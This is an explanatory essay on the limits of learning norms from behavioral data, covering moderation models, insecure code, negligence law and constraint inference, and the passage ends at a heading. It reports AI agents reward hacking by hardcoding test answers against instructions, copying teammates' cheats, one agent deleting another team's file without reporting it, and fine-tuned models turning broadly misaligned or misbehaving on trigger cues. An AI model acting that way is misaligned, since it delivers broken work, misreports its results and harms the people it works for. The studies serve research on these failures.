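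Language models can also inherit the problem from filters developers apply to their training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarizes research which found that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American Language, leaving it in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Reward models were also about 4% less accurate on text in this dialect. Filtering makes the dialect rarer in the data, and a defense that treats rare text as suspect would then penalize it again.

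In *Policy Over Purpose* (November 2026), Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post reclaimed the slur or used it as an insult. No system reliably agreed with these judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. The four systems sold or released specifically for moderation performed much like the others. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, so the results are weaker evidence about the best current ones.

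### A written policy or past decisions

A platform can show a system examples of its past decisions or give it written rules. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in September 2026 on Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public.

The researchers drew four sets of 1,000 posts from 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million labels. Two of them judged each post's text and images under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

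| Set of posts | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| Random posts | 2.7% |
| Posts Bluesky had labeled | 83.7% |
| Unlabeled posts most similar to the labeled ones | 34.6% |
| Posts from verified organizations, such as news media | 0% |

The researchers judged more than a third of the unlabeled look-alikes to be violations, so a model trained to treat unlabeled posts as acceptable would learn to accept those violations. The researchers also judged that about 16% of the posts Bluesky had labeled were safe, so the platform seems both to miss violations and to label safe posts.

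In the written-policy tests, the researchers gave models up to three parts of Bluesky's rules. The first defined the labels in 242 words, the second gave the reasons behind the policy, and the third gave detailed rules and exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed rules its human moderators use, so the researchers took the third part from Hive, the company whose software assigns six of the nine main labels automatically. The detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts models flagged and brought their decisions closer to the researchers' judgments.

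In the example tests, each model saw ten posts that Bluesky had given each label, along with ten safe posts. The researchers picked the labeled posts at random, or picked the most typical ones or the ones most similar to the post under review. Typical examples worked best. Similar examples made models flag far too many posts, especially as "rude". A likely reason is that a harmless post then appeared next to dozens of similar posts that Bluesky had labeled as violations.

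The next table compares the full written policy with typical examples on the random posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe posts that the model flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Model | Policy: precision | Policy: recall | Policy: F1 | Examples: precision | Examples: recall | Examples: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
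| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own system had a precision of 1.00 but a recall of only 0.12, for an F1 of 0.22. It flagged no harmless posts in this sample but missed nearly nine in ten violations. Gemini 3.5 found two thirds of the violations, but nearly half of the posts it flagged were harmless. On a platform with a million posts like these, Gemini 3.5 would find about 18,000 of the 27,000 violations and wrongly flag about 15,000 harmless posts. Whether that is better than Bluesky's system depends on what happens to flagged posts, because a false alarm does much less damage if it only sends a post to a human reviewer than if it gets the post deleted.

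The best results with the written policy and with examples are too close to rank. Only about 27 of the random posts were unsafe, so finding one more changes recall by about four percentage points. On the unlabeled look-alikes, which had far more violations, Gemini 3.5 again did about equally well with the policy (0.83) and with examples (0.84). Most of the other open models did worse with examples than with the policy.

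The written policy was faster and cheaper to use than examples. Examples made Gemma 4 about six and a half times slower because it had to process many extra images for every decision. They also raised the cost of using Gemini 3.5 about 2.7 times and GPT-5.6 about 32 times. A platform can also update a written policy by editing the text, while changing its examples requires new decisions about old posts. Majumdar and colleagues did not test how well models handle such changes.

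The study also doesn't show whether either method is fairer to dialect speakers. The researchers explicitly left bias for future work. Their safe posts came from verified organizations, which are unlikely to write in African American English or use reclaimed slurs, so a system could pass a test on those posts and still penalize the dialect.

### Models built to read a policy

Some companies train safety models to detect a fixed list of harms, and it can be hard to get these models to follow a different policy. On random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy, so the safety training seems to have made the model less able to follow new rules.

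With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer supplies a policy each time the model judges a text, so changing the rules doesn't require retraining. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it on several collections of harmful and harmless text, mostly involving chatbots. Its average accuracy was 82%, with an F1 of 0.78. A general model of the same size, gpt-oss-20b, reached 83% and 0.81 with a simple prompt, so special training for reading policies brought no clear advantage on these tests.

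Their own system, CourtGuard, first looks up relevant passages of the policy. One AI agent then argues that the text is harmful, another defends it, and a third decides. When the researchers replaced the safety policy with one for Wikipedia, the system identified vandalism with 90% accuracy without retraining. The test included only 100 edits, but it shows that a model can sometimes apply a new standard from a written description alone.

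A safety model that accepts a policy as input can still apply it badly. Shieldstral, a recent model of this kind, found 96% of the violations in a random sample of Bluesky posts, but it flagged 34% of all the posts when fewer than 3% were violations.

### Where written policies fall short

The most obvious problem is vague terms. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually classified posts the same way when given the same Bluesky policy, but Gemma 4 often classified a post as "rude" when Qwen 3.5 classified it as safe. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of cases. So a more accurate model would not settle them unless somebody first decided what "rude" should cover. The policy also contained 177 rules, and each model cited only about half of them when explaining its decisions on posts Bluesky had labeled.

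A single policy can also give conflicting guidance about the same post. The hate-speech policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to protected groups. A friendly use of a reclaimed slur arguably fits both descriptions. When Chance and Chang added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions.

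A single policy may also not suit every community. A sarcastic political attack may be normal in one Reddit community and forbidden in another. A platform could let each community write its own policy and have a model that reads policies apply it. But judging by Reddit's figures, local rules alone would not solve the problem, because many violations stay up even where moderators do not appear to want them.

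Enforcement may also differ from the written policy. Moderators in the Reddit study removed about one violation in twenty in 2016–17, so a model that applied the eight norms perfectly would remove about twenty times as many. Some users would welcome this, but others would see it as a new and much stricter policy, even though the wording had not changed. Some of the violations that researchers found in the Bluesky study may be mistakes by the platform, while others may be posts that its moderators allow under unpublished rules. The researchers were not professional moderators and could not tell from the posts alone which were which. A platform therefore has to say whether its standard is the written policy or the way its moderators apply it.

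Even a clear and well-enforced rule can depend on information the system doesn't have. For example, a policy might ban a slur except when members of the targeted group use it among themselves. To apply the exception, a system needs information about who is speaking to whom, just as the sepsis models needed information about whether a patient had chosen comfort care. The community members in Chance and Chang's study judged each post assuming that its author belonged to the group. A platform often can't verify this, and many users would object if it recorded their race or sexuality to moderate their posts.

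## Coding models: insecure code and cheating in the training record

Much public code was posted online without anyone checking it. Language models learn to program partly by predicting such code, so they also learn its common flaws. Developers then train the models further by rewarding code that passes tests, and some models learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. If developers train later models on records of this work, the cheating becomes part of the training data too.

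### Flaws that are common in public code

In 2021 GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, released Copilot, an assistant that suggests the next lines of a program. Its model had learned from open-source code on GitHub. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) explains that such a model produces the most likely continuation of the code before it, which may not be the best one.

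One of their examples is a shopping-list program that asks how many items the list will have and then reserves memory for them. A careless version in the language C looks roughly like this:

```
scanf("%d", &count);
items = malloc(count * sizeof(struct item));
```

If a user enters −1 or two billion, the program requests an absurd amount of memory and may crash. A safer version checks the number first:

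```
if (scanf("%d", &count) != 1 || count < 1 || count > 1000)
    return 1;
items = malloc(count * sizeof(struct item));
```

Suppose 60% of public programs like this one lack the check. A model that matched that frequency would leave it out 60% of the time, and a model that always chose the most likely continuation would leave it out every time. An out-of-distribution (OOD) defense would not flag the omission, because programs without the check are more common. The limit of 1,000 also has to come from someone who knows how long a shopping list can reasonably be.

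To measure how often Copilot wrote vulnerable code, Pearce and colleagues gave it 89 unfinished programs and asked for up to 25 completions of each. They designed the programs so that a simple working completion could easily contain a known weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable. Because the programs were designed to be risky, this rate may not hold for Copilot's code in general. The researchers didn't check whether the programs worked or whether an attacker could exploit the weaknesses.

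A later survey, *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), describes a study by Fu and colleagues that found security problems in 24.5% of the JavaScript snippets Copilot had generated in real GitHub projects. The survey concludes that newer versions of Copilot had improved but still produced insecure code. Developers have since replaced these tools, so the figures show how the problem began and are not estimates for the models of late 2026.

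Rewarding code that passes tests does not necessarily remove such flaws. Both versions of the shopping-list program pass a test that enters five items, so they earn the same reward, and training with a KL penalty leaves the ratio of careless to safe versions unchanged. A test that enters −1 would distinguish them, but someone has to think to write that test.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

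*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the only test is whether 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. A program that always prints "1, 2, 3" passes the test but can't sort. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write known test answers into their programs, sometimes despite instructions not to.

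The standard here is the intent of whoever set the task. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that when the purpose is to measure ability, a solution the task setter didn't intend spoils the measurement whether or not the model meant to cheat.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the company repeated each variant of a scenario five times. The table combines results from the two pages.

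| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition covers more than tricking tests. In one run, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, which tied with Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between them and the worst. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

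Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). According to a Chinese news report, the share of runs with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). These figures can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

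### How agents learn cheating from each other

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether cheating spreads this way. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and main predictions in advance. About 80% of the agents used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to write code that treated the test inputs as special cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty.

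When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file that showed each teammate's last submission and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, so an accepted cheat didn't mean that anyone had decided to allow cheating.

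Even when the file was empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions about the system accepting any code that passed the tests they could see. Among lone agents that received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and didn't receive it.

Other models responded less strongly. With one accepted cheat in the file, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

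Vaid also kept the cheat the same and changed only what the file said about it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

Approval encouraged copying, but many agents copied the cheat without it. Vaid gives two possible reasons for the copying. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, as people do when they see others break a rule and get approval for it. The cheat also gives agents a method that works in a task where every honest solution fails, which would explain why rejection did so little to prevent copying.

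The problems were designed so that honest work could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Cheating may spread less in ordinary work, where an agent can usually succeed honestly. It also did not always carry over to new tasks. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of those whose file had been empty from the start. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed, so most of the effect seems to have come from what was in their context.

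### When transcripts of cheating become the data

The effect could last longer if developers train a new model on such transcripts. Developers have a reason to keep the successful transcripts, and those in which cheating worked look successful.

Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at difficult programming tasks. They cheat in 100 of them and pass the tests each time. In the other 900 they work honestly and pass 300 times. If the developer keeps only the 400 passing attempts, the share of cheating rises from 10% to 25%. In Vaid's experiments, correct code always failed, so almost everything that passed the check was a cheat.

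A model that imitates the 400 transcripts will learn to cheat about a quarter of the time on tasks like these. A monitor that learns normal agent behavior from the same transcripts will not flag cheating as unusual, and a KL penalty that keeps a new agent close to the imitator will preserve much of the cheating. Cheating is permitted under the 5% threshold from the example of treatments A to D.

This depends on how often the agents cheat. If they cheated in 0.8% of attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Gray Swan's tests, cheating would make up only about 2.4% of the passing transcripts, and the same threshold would still exclude it. A monitor based on frequency therefore becomes less useful the more often agents cheat. Vaid recommends labeling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would remove many cheats from the record because the tests contain information about the task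 that the agents' behavior does not.

In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models on examples of cheating that did only minor harm. The models' rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. This suggests that a developer who tolerates minor cheating in training can end up with a model that also cheats in more harmful ways. However, all the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the result may not extend to very different work.

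### The same insecure code, with and without a reason

Some experiments keep the assistant's answers the same and change only the request. The best known comes from a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. The 2025 study fine-tuned language models on conversations in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant wrote code with security flaws, without any warning. The resulting models also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

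They then trained models on a second set of conversations, in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and did not find the same broad misbehavior. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), the assistant's answers were identical in the two datasets, and only the user's stated purpose differed.

A vulnerability scan would give both datasets the same result because it checks only the code. But in the first dataset the assistant puts an unsuspecting user at risk, and in the second it does what the user asked. Unlike the sepsis models, which had no information about why doctors stopped a drug, the coding models had data that included the reason for the insecure code, and this changed what they learned.

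The experiment shows that models can learn different things from two datasets in which an action is equally frequent. It doesn't show that identical data can produce different models, because the request is part of the situation, so the two datasets contain different situation-action pairs.

Giordani looked for this difference inside a model by measuring how training on each example would change some of the model's weights. The changes were often similar for examples from the same dataset, and unrelated or opposed for examples from different datasets. Giordani concludes that training on the two kinds of request can push the model in opposite directions.

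The evidence for opposition is weaker than it looks because Giordani subtracted the average change before comparing. If that average covers both datasets, any consistent difference between them will look like opposition. For example, changes of 10 and 12 point the same way, but subtracting their average of 11 turns them into −1 and +1. The measurements do support the weaker conclusion that the model distinguishes between the two requests.

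Giordani also disputes the name "emergent misalignment". When shown a harmful answer, the model fine-tuned on insecure code gave it about the same probability as an earlier version without safety training. The fine-tuning may therefore have worn away the safety training without teaching the model anything new. Giordani doesn't claim to have proved this. Under either explanation, the stated purpose of the code matters.

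### Telling a model during training that cheating is allowed

Reward hacking can have a similar effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with loopholes. The models learned to cheat, and they also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but didn't develop the broader misbehavior. Researchers call giving such instructions inoculation prompting.

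Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. They ran the training five times with each version of the instructions, one of which included the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. The researchers then scored them on ten measures of misbehavior outside these tasks. Models trained without the statement became clearly more misaligned, while those trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

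This comparison is less exact than the one with insecure code because in reinforcement learning each model writes its own answers, and the statement can affect what it writes. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute in which inoculation prompting made no measurable difference.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming answers that all cheated by writing in the value the test expected. They used the same answers in every version of the data, but in some versions they added an instruction to the request, such as to write code that works only on the given test. They then tested the models with ordinary requests.

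The models trained with the added instruction cheated less and solved more problems correctly than the model trained without it. With two of the four instructions, the model even did better than before training, although every training answer was a cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the improvement didn't come merely from changing the wording between training and testing.

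This is compatible with Vaid's finding that agents cheated more when a label described the cheat as accepted. Vaid's agents saw the label while choosing what to do, so it could act as permission, whereas Wichers and colleagues removed the instruction before the test. Their explanation is that a model trained on examples of cheating in response to a request to cheat learns to cheat when asked, while a model trained on examples of cheating in response to an ordinary request learns to cheat in general.

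Wichers and colleagues found similar benefits in three other settings: flattering users who were wrong, writing abusive replies, and judging restaurant reviews by an irrelevant feature. But the benefits depended heavily on the wording. In the flattery experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

The statement also has to be in the right place. Jose and Stastny first trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents to teach it that cheating was compatible with good behavior. The model then described cheating favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than cheating models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The researchers suggest that the documents may have strengthened an existing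 association between cheating and bad behavior. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, but their result suggests that a model's answers after such training are not a reliable way to judge whether it worked.

Calling cheating acceptable during training can limit what else the model learns from it. But the cheats remain in the data, and they are still unacceptable to people who need working code.

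### Misbehavior that returns in familiar settings

Dubiński and colleagues found that these remedies can hide misbehavior without removing it. The original study had found no broad misbehavior in models trained on the dataset with educational requests. In the retest, GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset misbehaved significantly when the test questions included cues from the training requests, such as a statement that the task was educational. After inoculation prompting, a harmless instruction could also set off misbehavior if it resembled the instruction used in training, even if it meant the opposite.

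Mixing bad examples with good ones did not solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, then asked it questions that were not about programming. Almost none of its answers were misaligned. But when they told it to format its answers as Python code, 22.3% were misaligned, and for GPT-4.1 the figure was 31.2%. Some misalignment of this kind remained even when only 5% of the mixture was insecure code. Training a model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations did not fully remove it either.

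These models were most likely to misbehave when a prompt resembled the harmful part of their training data. An OOD defense would flag the wrong prompts, because it treats unfamiliar ones as dangerous. A standard safety test could also miss the misbehavior, unless its questions happened to contain the cues that trigger it.

Even so, the remedies often eliminated misbehavior on ordinary questions and made it less frequent on questions with cues. Inoculation prompting left less misbehavior when the model had written its own training answers or the answers included reasoning. Both conditions are closer to how developers train current models, so these experiments may overstate the problem for those models.

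## What has to be specified beyond the data

Judges had to decide whether doing what others do is good enough long before anyone trained a model on records of behavior. A person is negligent if they take less care than the law requires and injure somebody as a result. Defendants accused of negligence often reply that everyone in their trade does the same.

### Custom in negligence law

In February 1899 a brakeman named Behymer climbed onto some freight cars in Big Sandy, Texas, to release their brakes. Everyone involved knew that ice covered the roofs. The engine pulled the cars to the main track and stopped suddenly. The jerk threw Behymer off balance, a projecting nail caught his trousers, and he fell between the cars. The railway argued that its liability should depend on whether the crew had handled the train in the usual way.

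The US Supreme Court disagreed. Holmes (1903), in *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer*, wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that the standard is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it. He accepted that freight trains normally bump and jerk, but a jury could still find that the crew had a duty to stop gently when it knew a man was on an icy roof. A log that recorded only how trains stopped would not distinguish this stop from the many other sudden ones.

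In a better-known case, the tugboats *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight on March 8. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost its last barge off New Jersey. Four other tows had sheltered behind the breakwater after the morning forecast on March 8. The evening forecast was worse, but the captains of the *Montrose* and *Hooper* missed it because their radios, which they had bought themselves, did not work.

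Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs liable. He conceded that in most cases "reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence", but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Strictly, he had no custom to overrule, because one company supplied its tugs with radios and the others left that to their crews.

Hand relied on reasons other than how many tugs carried radios. A suitable set was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of a coming storm. He also gave weight to the four tows that took shelter, because their captains had seen the same weather and had heard a forecast. On this reasoning, what a few well-informed people do can be better evidence of prudence than what the majority does.

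### How doctors came to set their own standard

American courts long let the medical profession's customs define the legal standard for doctors. Peters explains in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (2024) that the ordinary rule applied to doctors at the start of the twentieth century, but courts began deferring to custom as doctors' social status rose. Judges reasoned that jurors without medical training should not condemn what most doctors do, and that doctors, unlike manufacturers, could be trusted to put the public's safety ahead of profit. In 2017 the Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed a decision under which customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

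A standard like this works much like an out-of-distribution (OOD) defense, and Peters finds the same two errors in it. It protects doctors who use obsolete treatments and exposes to liability those who adopt a better one early. University physicians told him that following common practice was legally safer even when the methods were discredited. His worst example is the radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer. Oncologists were so confident of its benefits that they prevented clinical trials for decades, but the operation turned out to be worthless. Peters also quotes the physician David Eddy, who warned that defining proper care by measuring what doctors do would carry "a high risk of installing an inappropriate practice as the standard of care".

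In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers whose legal summaries courts often follow, approved a new standard for judging medical care. The standard is whether a doctor's peers, working under comparable conditions, would consider the care competent. Custom remains relevant, but a jury can reject it. By 2000, courts in about 40% of states had already begun to refer to reasonable care rather than custom. Peters, who advised the drafters, strongly supports the change.

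The new standard depends on what doctors approve of rather than what they usually do, so it replaces a descriptive norm with an injunctive one. Approval and practice often differ. Fifteen years after a major study showed that tight control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year. Doctors who skipped the tests were following common practice, but many of their colleagues would have considered this poor care. The new standard would not have ruled out encainide and flecainide before the CAST results, because many cardiologists approved of those drugs.

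Courts can go further and judge medical practice by an outside standard, as the Supreme Court of Washington State did in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025) describes the case. A 32-year-old woman had gone blind from glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease, but the court found her doctor negligent anyway. The doctors' custom may have been sensible. If a screening test gave a false alarm in 5% of healthy people, it would produce about 1,250 false alarms for each case it found. The Institute's drafters regard the decision as an anomaly.

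The fear that jurors will invent medical standards has less support. According to Peters, doctors win about half of the jury trials that independent medical reviewers think the patient should have won. Jurors seem to give doctors the benefit of the doubt when experts disagree.

A restatement is not binding in a state until its courts adopt it. For now, many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice, according to the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025). The Institute's *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court cited the new volume in March 2026, but in a free-speech case about counseling.

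### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The best argument for deferring to custom is that people often know more than they can explain. In *Intuition, Custom, and Protocol*, a lecture on the economist Friedrich Hayek, the law professor Richard Epstein describes traders whose conventions make no sense to an outsider. The traders may not be able to explain them either, but the conventions work, because people tried the alternatives and dropped them. Epstein calls survival a crude proxy for usefulness. He thinks it will eliminate the worst rules, though it may not select the best one.

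The data may reflect lessons that nobody recorded, which is a serious objection to writing a specification from scratch. An engineer who deletes every practice that no written rule supports will probably delete some that prevent accidents. The possibility of unrecorded lessons is also a reason to treat an out-of-distribution (OOD) defense as more than a statistical precaution.

But Epstein also describes cases where custom fails. It can fail after sudden change. Among Indigenous hunters in Quebec, whoever caught an animal owned it, and this worked until European demand for beaver pelts led to overhunting. The hunters then had to divide the land into territories, and he doubts that gradual adjustment could have achieved this. Custom can also fail when it harms outsiders. Two parties can both gain from a contract that harms a third, and they will continue the practice because it satisfies them.

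A simple rule tested against outcomes can be more accurate than experienced people's judgment, even when their tacit knowledge is real. Epstein retells the story of Cook County Hospital in Chicago, where doctors used their judgment to decide which patients with chest pain were having heart attacks. A rule developed from hundreds of cases used only the type of pain, fluid in the lungs and low blood pressure. It recognized heart attacks with 95% accuracy, compared with 75% to 89% for the doctors, and raised fewer false alarms.

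### Asking about a rule and asking about its facts

When a developer collects judgments as well as records of behavior, the wording of the question matters. Suppose a landlord bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive, and wants a program to enforce the ban from photographs. An obvious method is to ask people whether each dog has each of these features and let the program apply the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that this produces a stricter rule than people apply when they judge violations themselves.

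The researchers invented four codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which violated it. They collected 2,000 images or comments for each code and had 20 people label every item in each version of the task. In the descriptive version, people said which features were present without seeing the code, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if the person had ticked any feature. In the normative version, people read the code, said whether the item violated it and then gave their reasons.

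A larger share of people gave answers that amounted to a violation in the descriptive version, although the two versions should logically agree. For an average item, the difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and up to 8 points for clothing and comments. The share of items whose labels differed significantly between the versions ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals, and was 63% for meals that people found hard to classify.

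People also reported 11 of the 12 features less often when judging violations. Small differences like these add up. If people tick each of three unrelated features 20% of the time, 49% of them will tick at least one, compared with 39% if they tick each feature 15% of the time.

In a third version, the researchers told people what the judgment was for, such as whether a dog would suit a small indoor space, but still asked only about features. The answers still differed from the normative ones, so missing context does not explain the result. It also made no difference whether people gave their verdict before or after their reasons. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could hurt someone. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a trivial error in a description, but the same error in a normative judgment might leave the owner without a home.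 The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and tested them against people's normative judgments. Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations in all four settings. Using descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching a small model to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1%. Results in that setting varied a lot between training runs, however.

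If a model will decide whether something breaks a rule, the labelers should see the rule and judge whether each item breaks it. Each item needs several labelers, because their disagreement helps identify borderline cases. The developer should publish the exact question the labelers answered, so that nobody later uses factual labels to judge people. At a minimum, the test data should contain normative labels, even if the training data do not. This is affordable for simple cases. The researchers paid about $24,000 before tax for all their labels.

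Normative labels are not always the better target. A school that limits sugar for medical reasons may want a measurement in grams, not a lenient impression from a photograph. The labelers were also online workers in the United States and Canada applying invented rules to strangers' photographs, so the gaps could be different for people with a stake in the outcome. The researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gaps could be smaller for ordinary items.

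Some datasets use labels that don't separate how likely a behavior is from whether it is acceptable. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of 155,000 social norms that labels behavior as expected, okay or unexpected. "Expected" behavior may be a duty or just very likely, and "unexpected" behavior may be taboo or just unlikely. Cheating on an exam that everyone cheats on would fit both labels, because it is likely but taboo. The labels suit Ziems and colleagues' purpose, which was to describe regular behavior rather than judge it, but a developer would be mistaken to train a system to treat "expected" as "permitted".

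### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Collecting judgments is expensive, so researchers have tried to recover rules from behavior alone. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, a program knows what people are trying to achieve, watches what they do, and infers which actions they must be avoiding because of a rule. Scobee and Sastry introduced an influential version in 2019. In simplified form, it assumes that people choose a route τ with probability

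P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z if the rules allow τ, and 0 if they don't

Here r(τ) is the route's reward, and Z is the sum of exp(r) over all allowed routes. Forbidding a route that nobody took makes Z smaller, so the routes people took become more probable. The method searches for the prohibitions that most increase the probability of the demonstrations.

Suppose warehouse drivers can go through a storeroom (reward 3), through the packing area where people work (2), or along the main aisle (1). With no rules, the formula predicts they will use the storeroom on 67% of trips, the packing area on 24% and the main aisle on 9%. But in 100 recorded trips, they used the packing area 73 times and the main aisle 27 times, and never used the storeroom. If the storeroom is forbidden, the formula predicts 73% and 27%, which matches the recorded trips. The method therefore infers a ban on the storeroom.

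Inverse constrained learning improves on counting because it can allow some actions that are rare merely for being unattractive. Suppose there is also a long detour with a reward of −3, which nobody took either. Under the formula, there is a 61% chance that none of 100 drivers free to use the detour would take it, so its absence from the data is only weak evidence that it is forbidden. An OOD defense would block both the storeroom and the detour, because neither appears in the data.

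The method can't identify a harmful practice that is common. If driving through the packing area were forbidden, the formula would give 73 of the 100 recorded trips a probability of zero, so the method must conclude that it is allowed. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *NormGym*, such methods learn from "constraint-abiding experts". If the experts break the constraint, their violations count as proof that it doesn't exist.

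Allowing for occasional mistakes helps only a little. A method that allows for drivers breaking rules on 5% of trips could classify three or four trips through the packing area as lapses, but not 73. Nor could it classify the cardiologists' prescriptions of the heart drugs as lapses. The method would also infer a prohibition wherever people avoid something attractive, so it would treat the storeroom as forbidden even if it was only locked for repairs that month.

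### Learning from sanctions

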